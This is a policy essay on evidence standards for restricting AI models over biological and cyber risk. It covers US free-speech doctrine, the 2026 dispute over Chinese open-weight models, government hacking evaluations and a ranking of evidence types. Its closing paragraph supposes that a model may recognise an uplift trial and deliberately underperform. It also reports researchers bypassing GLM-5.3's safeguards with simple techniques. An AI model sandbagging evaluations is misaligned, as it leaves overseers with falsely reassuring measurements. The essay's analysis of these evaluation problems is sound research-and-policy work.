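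Under strict scrutiny, the court would also ask whether something less restrictive would work. The developer would argue that companies that make DNA could screen their customers and orders, without any limit on publishing weights. That argument and the null result in the laboratory would probably be enough to defeat the rule under *Brown*, so the department would have to persuade the judge that *Holder* is the better precedent.

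The burden of proof may be a bigger obstacle than the evidence. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required any licensing of speech to include safeguards, which Mark and Scher list as clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. Yet they favour precautionary licensing, which would make developers demonstrate safety first. If *Freedman* applies, that reverses the burden the Court required. Mark and Scher argue that content-neutral licensing does not need these safeguards, but a threshold based on biology may well not count as content-neutral.

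The requirement to decide promptly also makes good evidence harder to get. The laboratory trial took nearly eight months from its first session to publication, which a court is unlikely to consider prompt. Unless the developer runs such a trial before it applies, the department would have to rely on written tests, which overestimate what beginners can do in practice.

### While the case is pending

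A developer would probably ask for a preliminary injunction, an order suspending the rule during the lawsuit. To get one, the developer would need evidence too, because it would have to show that it was likely to win and would suffer irreparable harm without the order.

In March 2026 a federal judge in California refused to suspend a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, which Elon Musk's company xAI had challenged. The judge applied a test for commercial speech that resembles intermediate scrutiny. According to parts of the ruling reprinted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood, because the court had too little information. The judge criticised the company for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency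 Law*, 2026). The case has gone to the Ninth Circuit (IAPP, *xAI v. Bonta*).

In September a judge in Minnesota refused xAI's request to suspend a law against AI tools that make fake nude images of people. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) reports that he did not decide whether the law violated the First Amendment, because xAI had not shown irreparable harm. A third case, over Colorado's law against discrimination by AI, produced no ruling on the merits. Colorado, xAI and the US Justice Department agreed to pause the case, and a judge barred enforcement until the court rules on xAI's request to block the law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

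None of these laws restricts the release of weights, and early rulings like these do not settle what the Constitution allows. But they matter for SB 53, which many people see as a compromise because it gathers evidence without banning anything. Lawfare points out that laws requiring developers to publish information about risks can also face First Amendment review, so SB 53 is open to challenge too.

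A preliminary ruling could decide a case about open weights. If a judge suspends the licensing rule even briefly, the developer can publish the weights, and the government cannot recall them if it wins later. Leaving the rule in place delays publication by some months if the developer wins. Judges are supposed to weigh the harm to each side, so this asymmetry gives the government a good argument. But courts also treat even short losses of free speech as irreparable, so the argument is strongest if weights are not speech.

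### Which demand the law makes

None of these tests requires realised harm. *Brown* comes closest, because the Court told California to identify an "actual problem", but the state could have met the causal part of the test with good studies. The tests do not require observed misuse either, as the TikTok case shows. An advocate who says the government must wait for an attack, or even an attempt, is demanding more than the Constitution requires.

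US courts come close to requiring measured uplift when model weights count as speech, the rule depends on the weights' content, and the judge does not defer to the government on national security. An agency may face a similar requirement when its statute makes it show a significant risk. In most other situations, the government needs only a reasonable inference of harm, which a cautious reading of existing studies may supply. If Congress sets the threshold and weights are not speech, the government does not need to show even that inference.

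Prior restraints are unusual in that more evidence of past harm might not help the government justify them. Even if someone had carried out an attack with an earlier model, the government would have to show that publishing the new one would surely cause immediate damage. An incident shows that misuse is possible, but it rarely proves that the next release will lead to it.

The Supreme Court may soon have a chance to clarify the first step. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked it to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more", or only code with further signs of expression. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), and the justices have not yet decided whether to hear the case. A ruling for the company would make it easier for developers to argue that weights are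 speech, and so raise the amount of evidence a government needs. If New Jersey won, developers would have to show for each release that their weights express something.

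## The 2026 dispute over Chinese open-weight models

In July 2026, reports suggested that US officials might stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Technology companies signed a letter of protest, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply. The dispute began over trade with China and turned into one about how dangerous an open-weight model has to be before a government may restrict it.

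### Two complaints about Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) says that even sceptical observers thought K3 was about as good as the best public models of early 2026. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale, which means training it on huge numbers of Fable's answers. Within hours Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible.

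Kratsios's accusation was about how Moonshot had made the model, while others worried about what criminals or spies could do with it. The two complaints need separate evidence, because whether a model was copied does not determine whether it is dangerous. A ban on American companies using Kimi K3 would hurt Moonshot's business, but it would stop few hackers, because most would either fall outside the ban or ignore it.

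### The letter and Amodei's reply

The open letter appeared on 24 July. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* describes it as led by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, while Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, writes that Microsoft shepherded it. Shepard (2026) notes in Fortune that the letter mentions neither China nor Moonshot, and that wider use of open models could increase Nvidia's chip sales. Google and OpenAI signed the letter, and Anthropic was the only leading developer that declined.

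The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since the developer loses control and nobody can easily trace or reverse modified versions. Their first main argument against a ban is that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to detect and simulate attacks. Their second is that openness leads to better safeguards, because many outside researchers can look for weaknesses and fix them, whereas a closed model may fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect.

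The phrase "real and demonstrated harms" is part of the second argument. In Microsoft's text of the letter, openness makes possible protections tied to such harms, and the alternative is to assume that closed systems are safer. The signatories then ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" but don't explain when a restriction would stop being premature. A company could therefore sign while accepting quite strict rules. OpenAI signed, but in the Axios article *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, a spokesperson said the country needed a national framework for evaluating new models quickly.

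In his reply, which Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei rejects a ban and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He asks for tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disputes both of the letter's main arguments, and thinks open weights are at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop and to help attackers more than defenders.

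His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. The letter does not mention biology, and its argument about defenders is much stronger for hacking. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, points out that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their software with AI before releasing it. A case from that summer also supports the argument. According to Axios, Hugging Face used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in involving OpenAI's models because the safeguards on leading American models stopped them from helping. But one case cannot show which side gains more overall, and Saxe says that this depends on who adopts the new tools and how fast.

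### What the tests measured

Both sides could cite government tests. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2, released in June, with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

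The open models were also cheaper. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one Claude run, but it did not get as far.

The US testing body CAISI (2026) also judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking. It found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did, but seemed harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models.

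Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 at offensive security tasks but well behind the leading models. In a joint assessment, UK AISI and CAISI tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. It never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On a simulated company network, it completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* likewise found a meaningful improvement over GLM-5.2 but no confirmed success on the hardest problems.

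Advocates of open weights can argue from these results that each new open model adds little to what closed models already offer. Critics can answer that closed models come with monitoring and safeguards, so defenders have only a few months before attackers get similar abilities without those safeguards. The critics' argument looked stronger after the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. According to Z.ai's own figures, reported by Baptista and Chen, GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but clearly worse at turning them into working attacks (54.4% against 78.0%).

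In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Claude Mythos Preview had arrived, about five months after Anthropic announced it. That delay fits UK AISI's estimate of the gap. The researchers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards.

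Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI also found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The safeguard figures are less important than they look, because even if every trick had failed, a skilled attacker could have downloaded the weights and removed the safeguards. Weak safeguards mainly help people who lack the skill to do that, or who use the model through someone else's service.

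None of these tests measured uplift. Simulated networks are also easier targets than real ones. Those used by UK AISI have no defenders watching and no penalty for setting off alarms.

### Who has to prove what

Dries Buytaert's *Responsibility follows control* sets two conditions for blocking a release, under the heading "Require extraordinary evidence to block a release": the model would make catastrophe much easier, and blocking it would reduce the danger. The burden of proof falls on the government, but no harm needs to have occurred. Good measurements of uplift could satisfy the first condition.

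He reasons that several people can prevent harm after a model is released. The developer decides how to train and test it, but whoever builds a product with it decides what data it can access and which actions need human approval. He compares this to cars, where manufacturers must meet safety standards, drivers need licences, and bars can be liable for serving drunk customers. He would block a release only if such safeguards could not prevent a serious danger in time.

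The comparison works well for accidents and careless products, but less well for a hacker who downloads a model and builds his own agent, because he controls every layer. Buytaert accepts that if a model made catastrophe much easier, its release could be the last moment when anyone had meaningful control.

His second condition is particularly hard to meet for Chinese models. The United States cannot stop Moonshot from publishing weights in China, so an American ban may only change where people download them.

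David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, objects to the testing itself. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports that Sacks accuses Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. Sacks predicts that models will wait in long queues for approval, like drivers at the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), while China imposes no such constraint. He considers frontier AI "too powerful to centralize". In his view, people who want a regulator have to justify having one at all.

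Amodei answers that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the largest developers and favour smaller ones, for example by exempting companies with low revenue or training costs. Anthropic has also supported rules that would bind it. Axios reports that Anthropic endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, while OpenAI endorsed a weaker version without that requirement.

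Suspicion of regulatory capture is a good reason to check Anthropic's claims about its competitors and to prefer tests by UK AISI, which sells no models, but it is not evidence of whether GLM-5.3 is dangerous. Sacks also defended the order that took two Claude models offline in June because of one reported weakness. He could argue that an emergency order is different from a permanent queue, but the order left Anthropic with even less idea of what it had to prove.

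| Position | Who has to provide evidence | What happens if it is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Buytaert | The government, before it blocks a release | The developer publishes |
| Amodei | The developer must submit the model for tests | His July reply does not specify |
| Sacks | People who want a regulator | The developer publishes without compulsory tests |

### Is compulsory testing a middle way?

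In Amodei's view, whether open models pose more risk should be established by testing "rather than be decided in advance". Which of the two standards this implies, if either, depends on what the government does with the results. If the developer may release the model regardless of the results, the tests only provide information. If the government may block a model only after a test shows that it is dangerous, the rule is a mild version of the demonstrated-harm standard. If the model has to pass the tests before the developer may release it, the rule is the precautionary standard.

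Anthropic's other proposals lean towards the last of these. Axios reports that the company has proposed a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which would screen advanced models before release. Aircraft makers have to show that a new design is safe, so regulators can reject one without waiting for a crash. But regulators have long experience of which aircraft tests predict accidents, and nobody has comparable experience with AI models.

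Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, and how much that result matters depends on who has the burden of proof. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%. This would be weak evidence if the government had to show danger, but it would also make it hard for Moonshot to show safety, since the true rate could plausibly be as high as 45%. An attacker can also try more than once. If the true rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, nine attempts give about a 61% chance of at least one success, close to the best closed models' success rate on a single attempt. On a real network, though, the failed attempts might alert the defenders.

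Every version also delays the release while the tests are run. UK AISI and CAISI published preliminary results for Kimi K3 a week after it came out, and CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 in about three weeks. Delays this short would do little harm to most developers. The laboratory trial with novices ran for only eight weeks, but its results came out nearly eight months after it began, which is longer than the gap between open and closed models at hacking. Compulsory testing is therefore a fairly modest demand if quick tests are enough, but a severe one if developers need to measure uplift in a laboratory.

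The same pass mark would also affect open and closed models differently. Anthropic could release Fable 5 to the public because it had added safeguards to the model it sells to selected customers as Mythos 5. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so a tester would have to judge it without them, and it could fail where an equally capable closed model passed. The risk may justify that difference, but it would also protect developers of closed models from competition, even if all the rule's supporters had good motives. Amodei hopes that new training methods will make open-weight models safer.

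Compulsory testing works as a compromise when a model clearly passes or fails, but when the results are unclear, someone still has to choose between the two standards. Amodei's proposal would be much easier to judge if he stated which results would block a release and whether a model with unclear results could be released.

### Restraint by Z.ai and Moonshot

Two Chinese developers took precautions without waiting for anyone to demonstrate harm. One of them, Z.ai, delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, and gave only selected security partners access in the meantime. Z.ai had trained the model specifically to get better at finding security flaws. It promoted the model as an "open shield" for defenders and claimed that its models had found more than 2,400 such flaws.

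*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, observes that the episode made both sides more credible. Z.ai's caution suggested the danger was real, and its two-week delay suggested a developer could deal with it without keeping the weights private. But two weeks is very little time to repair other people's software. Z.ai also announced the length of the delay in advance, so it probably did not expect the tests to change its decision. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within days by warning about open-weight models whose hacking skills are close to the best available, although OpenAI had signed the July letter.

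Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from its model's training data, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, so it failed about twice as often. This kind of safeguard suits open-weight models because users cannot switch it off, though they may be able to restore some of the knowledge with further training. Removing the material also makes the model less useful to defenders.

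However, the previous Kimi model had scored only 33%. Although Moonshot gave up about 10 percentage points, its new model still scored 48 points higher. A regulator who looked only at the removal would see a safer model and miss the large increase in ability between the two releases.

Both companies treated capability tests as enough reason to act, which goes further than the July letter's requests to governments. They may also have wanted to avoid American sanctions. Either way, the precautions were a small burden, and both companies kept publishing their weights.

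### Weights from abroad

The main practical objection to American limits is that they do not bind Chinese developers. Stout points out that putting a company on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to it, does not stop an American from downloading its model. He adds that the emergency-powers law exempts informational materials, and that courts relied on this exemption in blocking parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. He would rather American developers protect their own services against distillation, since they can see suspicious accounts and patterns of use.

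MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that a ban could still partly work. Most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all of these companies are subject to American law. Banned models would move to the darker parts of the internet, where ordinary users would not look for them.

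The ban would probably stop careless or unskilled attackers more than capable ones. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, which take up about 160 gigabytes even when compressed to four bits each. That is too much for an ordinary laptop, but an organised criminal group could copy the file once and run the model on a rented server abroad. A foreign intelligence service would have no difficulty doing so. Meanwhile, American researchers and companies would lose access to the model.

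MacCarthy proposes cooperating with China to address threats from outside the United States. He suggests making safety tests a condition of selling any model in the American market, which would give Chinese developers a reason to accept them. Amodei also concedes that testing must be global to be effective, and thinks China may agree to limited cooperation because AI-assisted biological weapons threaten it too. Without such an agreement, compulsory testing would mostly bind American developers.

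This objection can be reason enough to reject an American ban, however dangerous the model is, but it no longer holds if China adopts the same rule. Someone who relies on it should therefore support an international agreement once the evidence of danger is strong enough.

### From October to December

In October Nathan Lambert, who defends open models in his newsletter Interconnects, argued that people warning about hacking with open-weight models had effectively made a falsifiable prediction and were likely to be wrong. More than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He thought the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos Preview in April.

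Disclosures of critical software flaws then surged and reported hacks increased, in what some people called "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He wrote that he should have been more specific about what he meant by "fine", and gave more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability rather than a disaster.

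This is a good example of someone revisiting a claim in public, but the prediction was too imprecise to test because neither side had said how many attacks, or how much damage, would count as harm. A disclosed flaw does not show that an attack occurred, since defenders find many flaws before attackers do. Investigators also often cannot tell which model an attacker used. Lambert describes a test in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from Firefox users who visited it. The test demonstrates a dangerous ability, but an attacker would still have to lure people to the site.

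The government meanwhile acted mainly on the supply of chips. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reported in mid-October that the government had not put the developers on the Entity List over distillation or imposed a general ban. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires licences for chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China. At the same time, American developers were restricting access to their models' outputs, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*.

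These measures could slow Chinese developers without anyone having to show that a particular model is dangerous. They also affect harmless models as much as harmful ones. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work if applied at the right points, even though developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Chips are one such point for delaying the next model, but controlling them does nothing about GLM-5.3.

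On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report that compares Chinese models to equipment from Huawei, which the government paid billions of dollars to remove from American networks. It finds that American companies already use the models widely and have no American open-weight alternative at the same price and performance. It recommends developing such an alternative, finding out where Chinese models are running, and punishing illicit distillation, among other measures. The Huawei comparison is about dependence on China, which would be a concern even if the models didn't help attackers.

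Amodei had asked for chip controls, action on distillation and mandatory testing. By December the first two had advanced, but the federal testing scheme was still voluntary and reportedly exempted American open-weight models. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and a month later the model ranked first among open-weight models on one independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026).

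## The evidence in each case, ranked from argument to incident

UK AISI and CAISI tested what Kimi K3 could do by itself. The 2025 laboratory trial measured what novices could do with a model's help, and Anthropic's reports describe what attackers have done. People on both sides of these disputes often weigh such findings against each other as if they were the same kind of evidence. One way to sort them is by how close they come to the harm people fear.

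### From argument to catastrophe

Each kind of evidence below shows something that the one before it cannot.

1. A plausibility argument. Someone explains how a model could help an attacker. Supporters of SB 1047 had to rely largely on such arguments, because they were worried about models that did not exist yet.
2. A benchmark score. The model answers a fixed set of questions, which shows that this particular model has some of the knowledge an attacker would need. A bad score can also be reassuring if the testers got the best out of the model. But leading models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks, so those tests can no longer rule the danger out, as METR points out.
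3. A task the model does alone, such as an attack on a simulated network. This shows that the model can use its knowledge over many steps and recover from mistakes.
4. Uplift in planning. Controlled studies such as RAND's and OpenAI's are the first evidence of what the model adds to existing tools.
5. Uplift in hands-on work. The novice trial tested whether people could carry out a model's advice as well as write it down.
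6. Attempted misuse. Volunteers do what researchers ask, but an attempt shows that somebody wants to do harm, has access to a model and chooses to use it.
7. An incident with an estimated counterfactual. The attacker did some harm, and investigators have estimated how much of it would have happened without the model.
8. A realised catastrophe. Society's defences failed too, and the harm reached the scale that people feared. No AI model is known to have caused one.

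A model completing a task unaided is stronger evidence of risk in hacking than in biology. If a model can break into a network by itself, anyone who can type an instruction has gained that ability. Even if a model designs a biology experiment perfectly, somebody still has to do the laboratory work.

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* proposes a coarser ranking with four tiers: theoretical arguments, "evals" (tests of a model on a computer), real-world uplift studies, and actual incidents or near misses. SecureBio builds evals, and the post is partly a defence of them. A benchmark costs tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and much less to run on each new model, while a large enough uplift study costs millions. The post argues that people who dismiss evals altogether are demanding evidence that nobody can produce as fast as companies release models.

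Two other proposals are less useful for comparing the cases. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts evidence into seven categories, including expert judgement and operational records, but does not rank them. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) ranks risks by the state of the evidence, putting observable ones, such as bias and job losses, ahead of speculative ones. This ranking favours frequent harms, because nobody can observe a rare catastrophe until it happens.

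### Why one ranking is not enough

SecureBio's author first calls uplift studies the very strongest evidence, then ranks incidents above them, and then admits that even an incident might not be conclusive. The hesitation is understandable, because a single ranking combines how close the evidence is to real harm with how well it shows that the model made the difference.

| Kind of evidence | Closeness to catastrophic harm | Proof that the model made the difference |
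|---|---|---|
| Plausibility argument | Very far | None |
| Benchmark score | Far | Very little, for lack of a comparison group |
| Task done alone | Far in biology, closer in hacking | Little, unless existing tools clearly cannot do the task |
| Uplift in planning | Fairly far | Strong, if the trial is large |
| Uplift in hands-on work | Closer | Strong, if the trial is large |
| Attempted misuse | Close | Weak |
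| Incident with an estimated counterfactual | Close | Moderate, depending on the estimate |
| Realised catastrophe | The harm itself | Weak, unless investigators can reconstruct what happened |

Evidence further down the table is closer to real-world harm, but the randomised trials in the middle give the strongest proof of cause. In a trial, chance decides who gets the model, so any large difference between the groups is probably due to the model. But the participants are volunteers with a harmless task and free materials. An incident has a real attacker and real victims but no control group. SecureBio expects the first biological attackers who use AI to be people who could almost have managed without it, which would make the AI's contribution especially hard to prove.

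Suppose the police find chatbot conversations on a foiled plotter's computer. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that more than half of the population uses AI in some countries, so many plotters there would have such conversations even if chatbots were useless to them. If 50% of plotters would have them when chatbots were useless, and 80% when chatbots helped, the discovery would raise the probability that chatbots help from 50% to only about 62%. A well-designed trial, with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm, would raise it from 50% to 94% if it found an effect, but that 94% would apply to volunteers in a laboratory. The content of the conversations could be much stronger evidence than their existence if it showed the chatbot correcting a mistake that would have ruined the plot.

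Some researchers doubt that trials should aim for proof. Based on a pilot study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concluded that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies and that a detailed description of how people use AI is more valuable, partly because regulators do not currently face a simple yes-or-no decision. But whether to allow the release of a model's weights is a yes-or-no decision, and a description alone would leave whoever makes it unsure how much the model had helped.

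*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI agents that run computer services, offers two rules that suit these disputes. No claim should go beyond the highest level of testing behind it, and higher levels of testing do not replace lower ones. Both sides have broken the first rule. Headlines reported RAND's null result on planning as "no effect" on the viability of attacks, while Brent and McKelvey argued from examples of what models can do that they already increase the risk of biological weapons.

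The second rule matters because evidence from trials and incidents is usually about older models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) makes this objection to incident reports and adds that they are too scarce to support robust estimates. When a new model comes out, the only evidence may be a benchmark score or a task the model did alone. A reader of SecureBio's post noted that positive results stay informative longer than null ones. If a model gives people uplift, a more capable successor presumably will too, unless its safeguards are better, but a null result doesn't show that the successor will also give none.

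### How medicine ranks evidence

*Prioritising between extinction risks*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that medicine's ranking of evidence doesn't apply to extinction risks because all the evidence about them is much weaker. But people in medicine apply the ranking less strictly than outsiders tend to think.

The familiar ranking of medical evidence puts randomised trials at the top and case reports, which describe individual patients, at the bottom. Vandenbroucke (2008), in *Observational Research, Randomised Trials, and Two Views of Medical Science*, argues that this order suits only the intended effects of a treatment. Doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, so without a trial a good drug can look useless. But they cannot consider an unexpected side effect when deciding whom to treat, so ordinary medical records can reveal it as reliably as a trial. For discovering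 new dangers, he reverses the ranking and puts case reports first. Rothman (2014), in *Six Persistent Research Misconceptions*, includes the belief in a fixed ranking of study designs. Australia's guidelines use separate rankings for separate questions, and *Extending an evidence hierarchy to include topics other than treatment* notes that some harms are too rare for trials to capture.

Misuse of AI is harder to classify because it is an unintended side effect for the developer but intended by the attacker, who chooses whether to use a model. If the best-organised criminals adopt AI agents first, attacks with agents will do more damage than attacks without them, even if the agents add nothing. Vandenbroucke's reason for trusting ordinary records therefore does not apply, and measuring how much AI helps attackers still requires a trial or something close to one.

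Medical regulators have withdrawn drugs on weak evidence. In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) found that the best evidence available before withdrawal was a case report or similar for 71% of the drugs and a randomised trial for only 6%. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* covers 95 drugs withdrawn because of deaths. It reports that randomised comparisons supported only eight of the decisions and suggests that regulators often applied the precautionary principle.

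This is a useful precedent for restricting a closed model based on a few incidents. But the studies include only drugs that regulators withdrew, so they cannot show how often similar reports did not lead to a withdrawal. The median delay between the first report of harm and the first withdrawal was six years. Drug companies also have to present evidence of safety before selling a product, and regulators can withdraw it later, whereas a developer can often publish an open-weight model without passing any required test, and no regulator can recall it.

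Medicine also has a way of adjusting the ranking. *Impact of low-dose aspirin on maternal haemoglobin levels during pregnancy*, a plan for a review of earlier studies, summarises a system called GRADE. Randomised trials start at high certainty and lose grades for faults such as imprecision or indirectness (studying something other than the question of interest). Observational studies start low but can gain a grade if the effect is very large. As evidence about attackers who use current models, the novice trial might drop from high to low, losing one grade for its wide interval and another for testing mostly undergraduates with the models of mid-2025. A series of cases like that of the hacker in Addis Ababa, who plainly lacked the skill for what he did, might rise from low to moderate.

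### The cases side by side

| Case | Evidence in hand | Version of the demand | Restriction at stake | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early biology studies, 2023–24 | Planning studies, with null results where there was a control group | Measured uplift | Limits on open weights | None imposed |
| NTIA report, 2024 | Arguments and a few incomplete studies | Measured uplift or similar | Ban on publishing weights | Monitoring recommended |
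| SB 1047, 2024 | Arguments about future models | "Empirical evidence", amount unstated | Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Veto, then a disclosure law |
| Novice trial, 2025 | Hands-on uplift, null result | Measured uplift | Safeguards and limits on weights | No new limits |
| Forecasting study | Predictions before and after the trial | Measured uplift, as a reason to change one's mind | None directly | Median risk estimate fell slightly |
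| Quiet years since 2022 | No known mass-casualty biological attack | Realised harm | Any limit based on biological risk | Too little data to decide |
| Cyberattacks, 2025–26 | Misuse and losses, with uplift judged by analysts | Observed misuse, which the attacks satisfied | Limits on the models used | Accounts banned, models still available |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Hacking tests of the model alone | None, since the developer acted first | General access | Selected users only |
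| June 2026 order | One report of a bypass | Technical facts and a fair process | Access for foreigners | Controls lifted after 18 days |
| US court doctrine | Whatever the government can offer | From none to near certainty | Licence to publish weights (hypothetical) | No ruling on open weights |
| Chinese open weights, 2026 | Hacking tests of models alone | "Real and demonstrated harms" | Ban on American use | No general ban, but tighter chip controls |

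Evidence closer to real harm did not lead to more restriction. The limits on Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and the weights of GLM-5.3 followed tests or a reported bypass rather than attacks. All three concerned hacking, where a model's performance alone is a fair guide to how much it helps an unskilled user. The limits were also temporary or easy to reverse, and a single company or official could decide on each one.

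The burden a restriction imposes explains some of this. In *The Environment and Disease*, a 1965 lecture, the statistician Austin Bradford Hill adjusted how much evidence he required to the action being considered. The historian Rosner (2015) recounts that Bradford Hill thought slight evidence was enough to restrict a drug for morning sickness, and fair evidence enough to replace an industrial oil that probably caused cancer. Pausing access to a closed model for two weeks is closer to replacing the oil than a permanent ban on publishing weights would be. But burden does not explain everything, since the June order was burdensome and rested on some of the thinnest public evidence in the table.

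Hacking is much more common than biological attack, so requiring observed misuse before restricting AI models is a fairly mild condition for hacking but would block restrictions for biological weapons almost permanently.

Developers of closed models have their usage records, while government institutes and nonprofits have only what they can test for themselves. Public consultations do not supply the evidence that companies keep private. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, government bodies and civil society organisations cited significantly more research and law. The study counted cited sources, so it may have missed unpublished results that companies described without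 citing a source.

The burden of proof mattered most where the evidence was inconclusive, as it was in nearly every case. People who wanted restrictions had to make the case to NTIA and to Governor Newsom, and failed both times. The June order put the burden on Anthropic, whose models went offline. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic accepted the burden itself and withheld the model. These are prominent disputes rather than a random sample, so they cannot show how often the burden of proof decides the outcome in general.

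### Whether weak evidence adds up

Hill gave a good deal of weight to similar results reached in quite different ways, but he warned that repeating one method may only repeat its mistake. In his example, researchers ask patients awaiting surgery for a perforated ulcer about recent domestic crises and compare their answers with those of hernia patients. A man whose wife has just left him must still have his ulcer treated at once, but he can put off a hernia operation. The ulcer patients will therefore report more crises even if crises do not cause ulcers, and repeating the survey would not remove the error.

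Epidemiologists call the solution triangulation. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) defines it as combining methods whose main sources of bias are different and unrelated. Agreement between the methods is most convincing when their biases would push the results in opposite directions. Pooling many small studies reduces errors due to chance, but it doesn't correct a flaw they all share.

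Much of the worrying evidence on biology is flawed because it involves no laboratory work. It shows that models score well on written tests, that experts rate their advice highly, and that trained biologists write better plans with them. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* makes a similar objection, concluding that existing tests do not provide strong evidence that models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons.

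Suppose someone starts with even odds on whether models double novices' success in the laboratory or make no difference, and that each of the three findings is twice as likely if models double success. If the findings are independent, together they raise the odds to 8 to 1, or 89%. If they all reflect the same book knowledge, the second and third add nothing, and the odds are only 2 to 1, or 67%. The novice trial's main result was about 2.6 times as likely if models made no difference as if they doubled success. Including it lowers the 89% to about 75% and the 67% to about 43%. Two people who accept every result can therefore still disagree about whether models probably help, depending on whether they count the three findings as separate evidence.

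The reassuring evidence also has shared flaws. The planning studies, the novice trial and most of the quiet years concern models that developers have since surpassed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* also suggests that a model may recognise an uplift trial and perform below its ability, which could account for a dip in the results of Claude Opus 4.6. If a model did this consistently, benchmarks, tasks the model does alone and uplift trials would all look too reassuring.

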